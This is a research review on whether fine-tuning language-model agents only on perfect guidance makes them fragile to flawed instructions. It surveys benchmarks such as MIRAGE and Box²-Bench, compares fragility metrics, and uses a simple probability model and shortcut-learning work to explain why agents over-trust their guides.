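# Does fine-tuning language-model agents on perfect guidance make them fragile to flawed instructions?

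## The question and how fragility is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps. At each step it acts, for instance by calling a software tool, clicking on a web page or moving through a simulated town, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that such systems work with little or no human oversight. Along with the goal, people often give an agent guidance, meaning information on how to do the task, such as a manual, a plan, a hint or a record of how someone solved a similar task. Good guidance saves the agent a lot of searching. But guidance can be flawed, because people forget steps, search tools retrieve the wrong page, and websites change after someone has written instructions for them.

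Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how well agents cope with imperfect guidance. They prompted models without training them, and most of the models did markedly worse when the guidance was flawed. Their limitations section leaves three questions about training open. The first is whether training only on perfect guidance makes a model "more fragile when later exposed to flawed instructions". The second is whether a model trained on some kinds of flaw can handle kinds it has never met. The third is which reasoning traces (the written-out thinking that accompanies the actions in a training example) do most to make a model robust. They pointed out that most of MIRAGE's tasks come from a generator, which can produce as many tasks and flawed manuals as a training experiment would need.

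"Fragile" has several reasonable meanings, so the answer to the main question can depend on which one is used. A single experiment can give a yes on one meaning and a no on another.

### Agents, manuals and training

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives an ordinary example of an agent with a manual. The manual is a skill, a folder of written instructions and scripts that Anthropic likens to an onboarding guide for a new hire. At the start, the agent loads only the name and a short description of each skill. When a user asks it to fill in a PDF form, it opens the PDF skill's main instruction file, then another file on forms, and it can run a ready-made script that lists the form's fields. If someone has since moved the script to another folder, the instructions are out of date, the command returns an error, and the agent has to find the script or read the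 fields some other way.

Fu and colleagues write the agent's situation as a formula. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and produces an action

*a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*o<sub>t</sub>*, goal, guide),

where π stands for the language model. The guide is part of the input at every step, so one bad line in it can affect many actions.

Developers can change π by fine-tuning, which means training a model further after its initial training. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually has experts write responses to a set of prompts, which the model then learns to imitate. For an agent, the response is often a trajectory, the full record of actions and observations on one task. At each point in the example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the expert's next token (a word or piece of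 a word). According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training models, this teaches the form of a task well, but not why the expert's path was good or what to do when a situation matches no example. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reported that developers still trained most language agents with SFT on expert trajectories.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses outcomes instead. The model attempts the task, a program scores the result, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely without prescribing the steps. RL requires an environment where the model can try, fail and start again, and a reliable way to score each attempt.

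Either method can count as clean training, which here means fine-tuning in which the guidance, task statements and tool results are always correct and sufficient. A model can therefore go through clean training without ever seeing an expert demonstration, if it learns by RL in an environment where every manual is correct.

### Guidance, task statements and target answers

Errors can enter an agent's work through the guidance, the task statement or, during training, the target answers. These are easy to confuse, and the right response to each is different.

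In MIRAGE, only the guidance is flawed. Fu and colleagues keep the goal clear and fixed, and they ensure that every task can be solved. If roadwork blocks a street on the recommended route, another route exists. The surroundings also contain clues that the guidance is wrong. For example, an agent told to pass three intersections may reach the edge of the map after two. A capable agent can notice the mismatch, work around it and finish the task.

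A flawed task statement may make the task impossible. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates such tasks by deleting a necessary condition from the user's request, and people checked that the remaining request had no answer. The agent should decline these tasks, and the refusal rate is the share that it correctly declines. When only the manual is wrong, the agent should persist, so an agent that always pushes on to some result could do well on that test and terribly on this one.

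Wrong target answers are a different matter again, since they belong to the training data. In SFT the guidance sits on the input side of an example and the response to imitate sits on the output side. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, trained models on examples whose input contained a misleading workflow (a step-by-step plan) and whose target was a solution that they had verified as correct. In symbols, they minimized

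−log π(τ⁺ | *x*, *W*<sup>B</sup>),

averaged over tasks, where *x* is the task, *W*<sup>B</sup> the bad workflow and τ⁺ the successful trajectory. The lower this number, the more probable the right solution in spite of the bad plan. So a model can train on flawed guidance without ever imitating a mistake. Had the targets followed the bad plans into failure, the same inputs would have taught the model to obey them.

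### Four types of flaw

Fu and colleagues classify flawed guidance as incomplete or incorrect, depending on how they made it. Incomplete guidance leaves out something the agent needs. For example, shopping instructions might omit the step of opening the product page before adding the item to the cart. Incorrect guidance contains something false. In their game, a weapon recipe might not produce a weapon. In their navigation tasks, they add one to or subtract one from some of the distances, so the directions might say to go four tiles forward when the turn comes after three.

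Underspecified guidance is correct but too vague to act on directly. An example is "Get the necessary ingredients," when a fuller version would be to get two ripe tomatoes from the farm, and olive oil and basil from the store.

Misaligned guidance was correct when it was written, but the environment has since changed. For example, the road where the agent is told to turn left may now be closed, or directions written in summer may mention red bushes that are under snow when the agent arrives. An author who reread the directions would find no error in them.

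Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are much harder for an agent to tell apart during a test than for the test's designer. An agent that finds no button where the manual places one cannot easily tell whether the manual's author left out a step, made a mistake or wrote for an older version of the site. This matters for their second question because a model that trains on incomplete manuals and then copes with outdated ones may have learned something general about doubtful instructions, or the two flaws may have looked alike to it.

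### Four ways to measure the damage

Let *C* be an agent's success rate with correct guidance and *F* its success rate with flawed guidance on comparable tasks. Three measures follow directly:

- The score under flaws is *F* itself.
- The loss from flaws is *C* − *F*, in percentage points.
- The proportional loss is (*C* − *F*) / *C*, the share of its former successes, net of any gains, that the agent loses.

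The conflict between the score and the loss also arises in image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on a changed set, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the changed images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. They reason that a better model tends to score higher on every test, so a high score under difficult conditions may reflect only general ability.

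Measuring the loss in points also has a drawback, because an agent with a 10% success rate cannot lose more than 10 points. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of deliberately corrupted prompts, introduced a proportional measure called Performance Drop Rate for roughly this reason: models and datasets start from such different levels that absolute drops may not be comparable. The measure is still used, for example in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead divides an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its baseline accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent that keeps 75% of its accuracy has a robustness of 0.75 and a proportional loss of 25%.

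Ratios are unreliable when the starting score is low. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700%, and that a starting score of zero can leave the ratio undefined. This matters for agents because an untrained model may solve very few tasks. If it solves two in a hundred with a correct manual and one in a hundred with a flawed manual, a difference of one task becomes a proportional loss of 50%.

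The fourth measure compares guidance with no guidance. Call the success rate without any guidance *N*. Then *C* − *N* is what correct guidance adds, and *F* − *N* is what flawed guidance adds or, if negative, takes away. Wang and colleagues report both differences for every model they test. Work on agent skills often reports only the benefit of good guidance. *SkillsBench* (2026), for example, found that carefully prepared skills raised success by 16.6 points on average, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the model and the software around it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) concludes from software tasks that a skill's usefulness depends partly on what the agent would have done without it. For the same reason, *FinSkillBench* (2026), on investment management, recommends that researchers break down such effects by the agent's starting level.

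Without *N*, an agent that ignores its manual can look robust, because it performs the same whether the manual is good or bad. People want selective reliance, meaning that an agent uses guidance when it helps and overrides it when it misleads. Such an agent has a high *C* − *N* and an *F* − *N* near zero or above. *N* cannot always be measured. Fu and colleagues left it out of their cooking tasks because the recipe also defines what the finished dish must contain, so an agent without the recipe would not know what to make.

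### An invented example

Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks with correct guidance, 30% with flawed guidance, and 20% with no guidance. After its developers fine-tune it only on examples with correct guidance, these rates rise to 80%, 50%, and 60%, respectively.

| | Before training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Success with correct guidance (*C*) | 40% | 80% |
| Score under flaws (*F*) | 30% | 50% |
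| Loss from flaws (*C* − *F*) | 10 points | 30 points |
| Proportional loss | 25% | 37.5% |
| Success with no guidance (*N*) | 20% | 60% |
| Flawed guidance compared with none (*F* − *N*) | +10 points | −10 points |

Whether training made this agent more fragile depends on the measure. Its score under flaws rose by 20 points, so it is not more fragile by that measure, and a company that expects poor manuals and wants as many tasks done as possible should still choose the trained version. But it is more fragile when measured by the loss from flaws, which tripled from 10 points to 30, or by the proportional loss, which grew from 25% to 37.5%. The last row shows that before training, the agent did better with a flawed manual than with no manual, but after training it did worse.

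The loss can also rise while the proportional loss falls. Had the trained agent scored 64% with flawed guidance, its loss would have been 16 points, more than the original 10, but its proportional loss would have been 20%, less than the original 25%. Had it scored 25%, clean training would have lowered the score with flawed guidance, a much stronger claim than that the gap widened. The same agent can therefore be more fragile by one measure and less fragile by another, so any result about fragility has to name its measure. Lv and colleagues, for example, mostly plot the change in accuracy from an undisturbed baseline and give the underlying scores in an appendix. The change alone doesn't show whether the score with flawed guidance rose or fell.

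Part of the wider gap may be due to the agent being better overall. Taori and colleagues account for this by fitting a trend across many ordinary models that predicts a model's score under difficult conditions from its score under normal ones. They call a model's distance above or below that trend its effective robustness. If ordinary agents that score 80% with correct guidance typically score 60% with flawed guidance, the invented agent's 50% is 10 points below the trend, even though it improved.

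Comparing the agent before and after training measures the effect of the training as a whole. It cannot isolate the effect of training on clean manuals, since any fine-tuning on those tasks might have widened the gap. To isolate that effect, the developers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same tasks for the same length of time, with some of the manuals flawed but the target answers still correct.

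## How agents handle flawed guidance without training for it

Flawed guidance makes language models fail tasks they would otherwise complete, even when they haven't been fine-tuned on guidance. This loss is the baseline for judging whether fine-tuning on perfect guidance makes models more fragile. In four 2026 studies of models as released, the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than half of all tasks.

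### How MIRAGE builds its guides and corrupts them

In MIRAGE's navigation tasks, a program generates a village on a 12-by-12 grid, and the agent sees only the nine tiles around its position. A path-finding algorithm finds the best route, and the program turns it into written directions in one of three formats. Tile-based directions give exact moves, such as three tiles north and then a left turn. Turn-based directions refer to intersections, and landmark-based directions refer to things along the route, such as a house on the front right. An agent can follow tile-based directions without looking around, but the other two formats require it to observe its surroundings.

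Fu and colleagues then either introduce errors into the text or change the village. In the text, they give the wrong number of turns and the wrong distances, and they add landmarks so that an attentive agent can catch the error. In the village, they close roads, change the season, and send pedestrians into the agent's path. If a closed road leaves no other route, the program moves the barrier or generates a new map.

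In the cooking tasks, the agent collects ingredients from a farm, a store and several harbours, then prepares a dish. The correct guide contains a recipe and lists where to find everything. Flawed versions leave out the locations, describe the steps vaguely or give the recipe for a similar dish. In other versions, the guide is unchanged but a crop has disappeared from the farm, and the program makes sure the agent can get it somewhere else.

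In the game, the agent must craft a weapon and defeat a boss. The program picks the boss, then a weapon that works against it, and places the materials so that the agent can carry everything it needs. In the version with incorrect guidance, the guide contains a false recipe for the weapon. The agent can look up the true recipes at any time with a single command.

MIRAGE also has 450 tasks on WebArena, a set of working test websites that includes a shop and a forum modelled on Reddit. Fu and colleagues completed all the tasks themselves and converted their clicks into written steps. They made flawed versions by dropping a step, altering the names of buttons and links, or having a language model rewrite the steps in looser wording.

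### Scores with correct, incorrect and no guidance

Fu and colleagues tested five models on the generated tasks, with one worked example in the prompt and 100 tasks per condition. The main results use ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was the strongest model overall. Five people also tried a subset of the tasks.

| Success rate | Correct guidance | Incorrect guidance | No guidance |
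|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 72% | 30% |
| Navigation, people | 96% | 72% | 44% |
| Game, GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 12% | 16% |
| Game, people | 61% | 44% | 33% |

In navigation, GPT-4.1-mini scored 13 points lower with incorrect directions than with correct ones, but still far higher than with no directions. In the game, a false recipe lowered its score by 58 points, from 70% to 12%, although it could have looked up the true recipes with one command. The 70% score has a standard error, which indicates how much a score might vary with a different sample of tasks, of 18 points, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling. The model also scored four points lower with the false recipe than with no guide, but this difference could easily be chance, since the standard errors of those two scores were about six and eight points.

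The 13-point loss in navigation combines two opposite results. The 85% is an average over all three formats, while the 72% covers only tile-based and turn-based directions. With tile-based directions, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 100% to 68% when some distances were wrong. The other four models lost between 56 and 79 points, with the largest drop in Qwen-3-14B, from 99% to 20%. With turn-based directions, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 64% to 76%, probably because the incorrect versions include extra landmarks, which may have helped more than the wrong counts hurt. The tile-based results are therefore a better guide to what happens when an agent that follows exact directions almost perfectly meets a small error in them.

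Some flaws did little damage. GPT-4.1-mini made 98% of its dishes with a correct guide and at least 91% with each type of flawed guide. Qwen-3-14B fell from 88% with a correct guide to 46% when the guide no longer matched the kitchen or the farm. Across the generated tasks, missing or vague information generally hurt less than false or outdated information. Fu and colleagues suggest that models can often fill gaps with general knowledge from their initial training.

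Missing steps reduced success more on the websites. GPT-4o completed 87% of the forum tasks with a full set of steps, 37% when one step was missing, and 11% with no steps. Removing one step therefore eliminated most of the guide's benefit, though the incomplete guide was still much better than none. In a further experiment on the same forum, Fu and colleagues removed a quarter, half or all of the steps. Success fell steeply, and with half of the steps missing it was sometimes lower than with no guide.

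The researchers describe people as generally robust and suggest that flaws may even make them pay more attention. In the game, participants did better with vague guides (83%) and outdated ones (78%) than with correct ones (61%), but this is weak evidence because only five people took part and they attempted only a subset of the tasks. In navigation, incorrect directions lowered their score by 24 points, a larger drop than GPT-4.1-mini's. The human scores are better evidence that the tasks can be solved than that people cope well with bad instructions.

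### Noticing a flaw and recovering from it

An agent can fail because it doesn't notice the flaw, or because it notices but does nothing useful about it. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1-mini's failures and found that 77% of those in navigation with altered directions came from not noticing the flaw. In the game, the altered guide more often misled the agent.

One cooking run failed even though the agent noticed the problem. The agent followed its guide to the farm for corn, but the corn was not ripe. It then went to the store and saw corn on sale, but it treated the guide's suggestion to get corn from the farm as a rule, so it bought none and went back to cook without it.

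Other ways of prompting the model helped little. With Plan-and-Solve, in which the model plans one stage at a time and a separate agent carries out the plan, GPT-4.1-mini scored 56% in navigation with correct directions and 25% with incorrect ones. Reflexion gives the agent up to three attempts and has it write down lessons after each. It raised the score with incorrect directions from 72% to 75%, but the score stayed at 12% in the game with the false recipe.

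Fu and colleagues warned the agent about the kind of flaw to expect and showed it an example of an agent recovering from that flaw. When ingredients were missing from the kitchen, the warning raised the success rate from 48% to 60%. When distances were wrong, the rate fell from 22% to 16%. With a correct recipe, it fell from 65% to 58% because the agent began to doubt accurate instructions and depart from them. The two declines may be noise, but it makes sense that general suspicion would help when a flaw is easy to spot and repair, and otherwise lead to new mistakes. Training that makes an agent more suspicious could have the same side effect, so any gain with flawed guidance has to be weighed against any loss with good guidance.

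### Misleading workflows and newer models

The models in MIRAGE date from 2024 and 2025. Wang and colleagues tested three from 2026 (Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2) on their own benchmark, Box²-Bench. It covers mathematics, software engineering, web research and the use of business software tools, with 30 tasks in each area. Every task comes in five versions that differ only in the workflow that the model receives:

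- no workflow;
- a good workflow of eight steps;
- a bad workflow of eight steps;
- a partial workflow, which stops after the first four good steps;
- a mixed workflow, which continues those four good steps with four bad ones.

One language model wrote the workflows and another reviewed them. A bad workflow had to be plausible. It began with bland preparation, made one consequential mistake at the fifth step and built on it to the end. The reviewer rejected obvious mistakes, which a capable model would simply correct. In an example from a related test on open models, the task is to count the rearrangements of six numbers that have an order dividing 6 (roughly, those that return the numbers to their starting positions after six repetitions). Partway through, the workflow replaces "divides 6" with "equals 6", which leaves some out.

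Compared with no workflow, good workflows raised the score in eight of the twelve model-area pairs (three models, four areas), made no difference in three and lowered it in one. Bad workflows lowered the score in all twelve, by between 2.3 and 43.3 points. The largest drops were in mathematics, where Gemini fell from 76.7% to 33.3% and GLM from 80% to 40%, while DeepSeek fell only from 76.7% to 66.7%. Some of the small drops mean little on their own, since 3.3 points is a single task when 30 tasks are scored as pass or fail. But drops in all twelve pairs would be unlikely if bad workflows were harmless.

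Comparing the partial and mixed versions separates the harm of false advice from the harm of missing advice. Stopping a good workflow halfway usually changed the score little. In ten of the twelve pairs, continuing it with bad steps gave a lower score than stopping. In mathematics, Gemini solved 80% of the problems with the partial workflow and 43.3% with the mixed one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as inertia, meaning that a model that has begun to rely on a workflow keeps relying on it after the advice turns bad. The comparison supports a simpler conclusion, that adding four misleading steps is worse than giving no further advice. It doesn't establish that the good opening made the models more likely to follow the bad steps, since most of them did even worse when the workflow was bad from the start.

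Wang and colleagues also compared how open Qwen models of different sizes handle bad advice, using problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and task | No workflow | Good workflow | Bad workflow | Bad compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME | 16.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | +3.3 points |
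| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | −20.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 76.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% | −26.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WebShop | 20.8% | 35.8% | 15.2% | −5.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% | −9.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B, WebShop | 28.6% | 40.8% | 17.2% | −11.4 points |

On both tasks, the bad workflow hurt larger models more, compared with having no workflow. Larger models still solved more tasks with the bad workflow than smaller ones did, because they had more successes to lose and lost many but not all of them. Size therefore improved scores under flawed guidance without making the models better at ignoring bad advice. The WebShop results are stronger evidence because they cover 500 tasks rather than 30.

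Box²-Bench's bad workflows are designed to mislead, so its scores don't measure how often ordinary manuals do this much damage. Wang and colleagues later trained two of the open models on such workflows, but the scores above are from before that training.

### Wrong instructions to code models

Program repair is a clean test of bad advice because running the program shows whether the repair worked. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with a correct diagnosis of the bug, a confident but wrong diagnosis, or no diagnosis. One program crashed because it called a function `to_back` whose name was misspelled as `to_backt` in its definition. The wrong diagnosis blamed the function for turning right, so the model edited that function and left the misspelling alone.

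GPT-5.3 Codex repaired 518 programs with the correct diagnosis and 459 with the wrong one, a loss of 11 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 485 repairs to 323, a loss of 30 points. The other three models (Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) lost between 16 and 30 points, and all three did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

In a separate prompt, Jaiswal and colleagues also asked the models whether each wrong diagnosis had identified the real cause of the bug. The models mostly answered that it had not, yet they had followed the advice when writing the repair. Jaiswal and colleagues call this blind obedience. Like the agent that saw the corn in the store and didn't buy it, the models could recognise the problem but did not act on it.

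Some of these failures may reflect deference to the user rather than misplaced trust in the advice. The diagnosis is closer to a command than MIRAGE's manuals are, and an order to change a particular function doesn't invite doubt the way a question about whether the diagnosis is correct does. A programmer given that order might also carry it out, though a good one would mention the real bug or fix it as well. The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered. Jaiswal and colleagues tried higher reasoning settings and conclude that more thinking doesn't help, but they ran that test on repairs without an outside diagnosis and capped each response at 5,000 tokens, which most of the models used up before writing any code. Whether longer reasoning would help a model resist a wrong diagnosis remains untested.

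In another experiment, the models received up to five more rounds of wrong advice, each accompanied by a test that their program failed. They didn't become more likely to stop following the advice as the failures continued. The experiment included only programs that the model had already made worse by following bad advice, so it describes the most stubborn cases rather than typical behaviour.

### Noisy users and tools

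Clean training, as defined here, also includes correct task statements and tool results, and agents are sensitive to errors in those too. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of noise to existing tests of customer service, everyday errands and question answering. User noise makes the user's messages vague, contradictory or rambling. Tool noise makes a tool fail or return incomplete, false or distracting results. They took the types of noise from records of real conversations, then tuned a model to write noise that would lower a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

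Noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8% across 24 models. This must be a proportional loss, since most of the drops in points are smaller. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 81% on the customer service test τ²-Bench without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Tool noise did much more harm than user noise on that test, but only slightly more on VitaBench, the test of everyday errands. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that models can often guess what a muddled user meant, but not what a broken tool would have returned. For most models, noise did more harm in the middle of a task than near the beginning or end.

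They also report that reasoning models, which think at length before acting, were no more robust than other models and often less so. They say these models tend to treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an elaborate argument around it. The scores are more mixed than that. With tool noise on τ²-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept 78% of its original score with extended thinking and 68% without it, and GLM-4.6 kept 75% with it and 65% without. In question answering, GLM-4.6 did better without extended thinking.

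Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to training. Developers usually screen the data for reasoning models strictly and remove the noise, so the models first encounter noise during testing or use. This explanation is close to the hypothesis that clean training causes fragility, but they offered it after the fact. They trained no models and did not compare models that differ only in how clean their training data was.

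### Why these results don't identify a cause

All four studies found substantial performance losses in models that the researchers had not fine-tuned on any guidance. An agent can therefore be fragile without training on perfect guidance, so fragility after such training doesn't prove that the training caused it.

The makers of these models had also already fine-tuned them before release on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. If nearly all of those requests were sound, the models may have learned that following instructions works, and their existing fragility could come from clean training on a large scale. It could also come from the initial training on ordinary text, or from a lack of skill at working out what to do when a plan fails. All three explanations predict that released models will do worse with bad guidance. To choose between them, researchers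 would have to compare versions of one model from before and after a known change in its training data, and none of these measurements include that comparison.

Very weak models are a poor baseline for this comparison because they succeed too rarely for flawed guidance to lower their scores much. When Fu and colleagues tested some small models on navigation tasks, Llama-3.2-3B solved none, whatever kind of directions it was given, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 14% with correct directions and 8% with incorrect ones. A wider gap after clean training could simply mean that the model had learned to do the tasks.

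## What a model can learn when its guidance is never wrong

Clean training might make an agent fragile because always obeying the guidance works as well on perfect data as checking it first. Suppose every manual in an agent's training is correct. An agent that always obeys its manual will complete every task, and so will one that first checks each instruction against its surroundings. An agent that has memorised the tasks and skips the manual may do just as well. Their scores will differ only when a manual is wrong or a task is new.

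### What the training loss leaves open

Let *s* stand for everything the model has in front of it when it chooses an action, including the goal, the guide and the observations so far. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of training examples with that input, and *a*⁺(*s*) the expert's action. SFT minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*⁺(*s*) | *s*),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If an input never occurs in training, *p*(*s*) is zero and its term disappears, whatever the model would do there. Two models that behave alike on every training input therefore have the same loss, even if one of them would walk into every closed road. More clean examples don't change this, because they contain no closed roads either. Wang and colleagues make the same point about training only on bad workflows, where the loss cannot separate a model that rejects bad advice from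 one that ignores all advice.

More generally, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others). So the argument from unseen inputs shows that clean training allows fragility, but not that it causes fragility. A network uses the same parameters for every input, so training on open roads also changes what it does at closed ones, possibly for the better.

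### Flaws that the environment announces and flaws that take judgement

Training an agent only on correct guidance may fail to teach it the right response to a flaw, or may discourage that response. Which happens depends on how the agent would find out about the flaw.

Suppose the guide sends the agent down a street and the environment returns the message "road closed". If every road in training was open, the message never appeared, so the loss has no term for it. The agent may turn back, because it learned what a closed road is from its initial training on ordinary text, or it may keep trying to go forward. Lv and colleagues test agents with such messages, including a notice that a new ID number has replaced an outdated one. They point out that error states, empty results and corrections can be rare or absent in training.

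Suppose there is no message. The guide's instruction is to turn left at the red house, and the agent sees a house that looks more brown than red. Doubts like this occur in clean training because the agent sometimes misreads its surroundings or loses count. These doubts are always mistaken, though, and the expert's action always agrees with the guide. If the model gives a 30% probability to departing from the guide, its loss on that example is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. If it gives departing only 1%, the loss is about 0.01. Training therefore lowers this probability, and no example raises it.

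An agent with fallible judgement will sometimes doubt correct guidance. Training on perfect guidance gives it plenty of practice at setting those doubts aside, and it may go on doing so when they are justified. An agent that could spot errors perfectly would find none during this training, so it would have no occasion to unlearn its response to them.

Many real flaws fall between these examples. Lv and colleagues also test a tool that returns an empty result with no warning. The agent can see the result but has to infer that something went wrong.

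### A two-action illustration

A simple probability model can illustrate the effect of judgement, though it is not a finding about real agents. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions, exactly one of which is right. The guide recommends the right action with probability *r*. The agent's own evidence points to the right action with probability *q* = 0.8, and the two sources err independently.

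When the sources agree, the agent has nothing to decide. When they conflict, either the guide is right and the evidence wrong, which has probability *r*(1 − *q*), or the reverse, which has probability *q*(1 − *r*). The agent should therefore follow the guide only if

log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) > log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Each side is the logarithm of the odds that a source is right. The right-hand side is log 4, or about 1.39. The left-hand side is 2.20 when *r* is 0.9 and 4.60 when *r* is 0.99, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. If the guide is always right, no contrary evidence short of certainty justifies departing from it. Always obeying is therefore correct on the training data, but it becomes a mistake if the agent later receives guides with *r* below 0.8.

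The table gives the success rates on a task of five independent steps, all of which the agent must get right.

| Rule | Guide always right (*r* = 1) | Guide right 70% of the time (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the guide | 100% | 16.8% |
| Always trust own evidence | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Follow the guide in half of the conflicts, at random | 59.0% | 23.7% |

No strategy beats always following the guide in training where the guide is never wrong. With the poorer guide, this strategy succeeds about half as often as ignoring the guide, because small differences at each step multiply over five steps.

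Suppose an agent at first follows the guide in half of the conflicts, and training on perfect guidance teaches it to follow every time. Its score with flawed guidance falls from 23.7% to 16.8%, and its loss from flaws grows from about 35 points to 83. But training usually teaches skill too. If the untrained agent also got one action in ten wrong, whatever the advice, it would have started at 34.9% with perfect guidance and 14.0% with flawed guidance. Training that removed those errors and taught total obedience would then raise the score with flawed guidance slightly, from 14.0% to 16.8%, while the loss from flaws grew from 21 points to 83. The same increase in obedience can therefore accompany a higher or lower score with flawed guidance, depending on how much skill the agent gains.

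The model also suggests that adding a few flawed guides to the training data may have little effect on how an agent handles weak doubts. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, *r* is 0.9, and an agent with *q* = 0.8 should still follow the guide in every conflict. But real agents are surer of some observations than of others. With *r* = 0.9, an observation that is right 95% of the time should override the guide, since log(0.95/0.05) is 2.94 and log(0.9/0.1) is 2.20. If the guide were never wrong, even strong evidence should not override it.

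### Answer marks that are always right

The closest test of this reasoning in language models comes from Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The right option had the note "Reward: 5" next to it, and each wrong option had "Reward: 0". The target answers were always correct. At test time they moved the "Reward: 5" note to a wrong option, and the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. Copies trained on the same task without notes chose it on only 12% to 16%. With the notes removed, the models trained with them still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly, so they had kept most of the ability they failed to use when the notes were misleading.

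To isolate the effect of perfect guidance, Jia and Wu also varied how often the mark was right in training while keeping every target answer correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they trained copies of Qwen3-8B with marks that were right either half the time or always. The copies trained on marks that were right half the time followed a misleading mark on 5.3% of questions, while those trained on perfect marks did so on 94.6%. In the run for which they give accuracy, the score with misleading marks was 89.6% after the first kind of training and 2.8% after the second. So training on perfect marks lowered the score with misleading marks, as well as widening the gap.

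On mathematics questions, the models began to follow the marks strongly once the marks were right about 88% to 94% of the time in training. Models trained with half-right marks solved 81% to 87% of these questions without any mark. The result roughly matches the two-action model, which predicts that the switch happens exactly when the guide becomes more reliable than the agent. However, the switch was gradual, and the models' own accuracy also changed, falling to between 32% and 41% when the marks were always right. Jia and Wu do not explain what caused that fall, which did not occur on the common-sense questions.

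They also tried including an instruction in every training example to ignore the marks. The models still followed misleading marks 99.4% to 99.9% of the time. This is to be expected, because the marks still agreed with every target answer, so following them did not increase the training loss.

A mark beside an answer is much simpler than a manual, and choosing a letter is not an agent's task. Even without training on marks, a copy of Qwen3 trained on general instructions followed misleading marks on 59.7% of questions. Jia and Wu acknowledge that training on unmarked questions may have taught their comparison models to resist the marks. If so, part of the difference comes from resistance the comparison models learned, rather than obedience the other models learned.

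### Shortcut learning

Always following the mark is an example of a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more challenging conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new images of the same kind, but no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape. The training images could be classified by position, shape or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the data indicated which rule the designers wanted.

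An agent trained on perfect manuals could learn the intended rule, which is to follow the manual when it fits the situation, or a shortcut, which is to follow it regardless. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a network might learn the shortcut. It distinguishes a clue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). The researchers generated data containing two clues and amplified one. In one set-up, networks relied too heavily on a clue that was right 85% of the time, at the expense of one that was right 90% of the time, because the less reliable clue's signal was 64 times as strong. This tendency was much weaker in linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs.

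Written guidance probably has high availability, because an agent can copy "turn left" straight into an action, whereas checking the instruction against a map takes several steps of reasoning. The two-action model leaves out availability, which might lead real networks to start over-trusting a guide while it is still less reliable than their own judgement. Jia and Wu's models showed no sign of this. They switched to following the guide when its reliability equalled or slightly exceeded their own accuracy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that availability increases as a shortcut agrees more often with the true label, so perfect guidance may be more available as well as more reliable.

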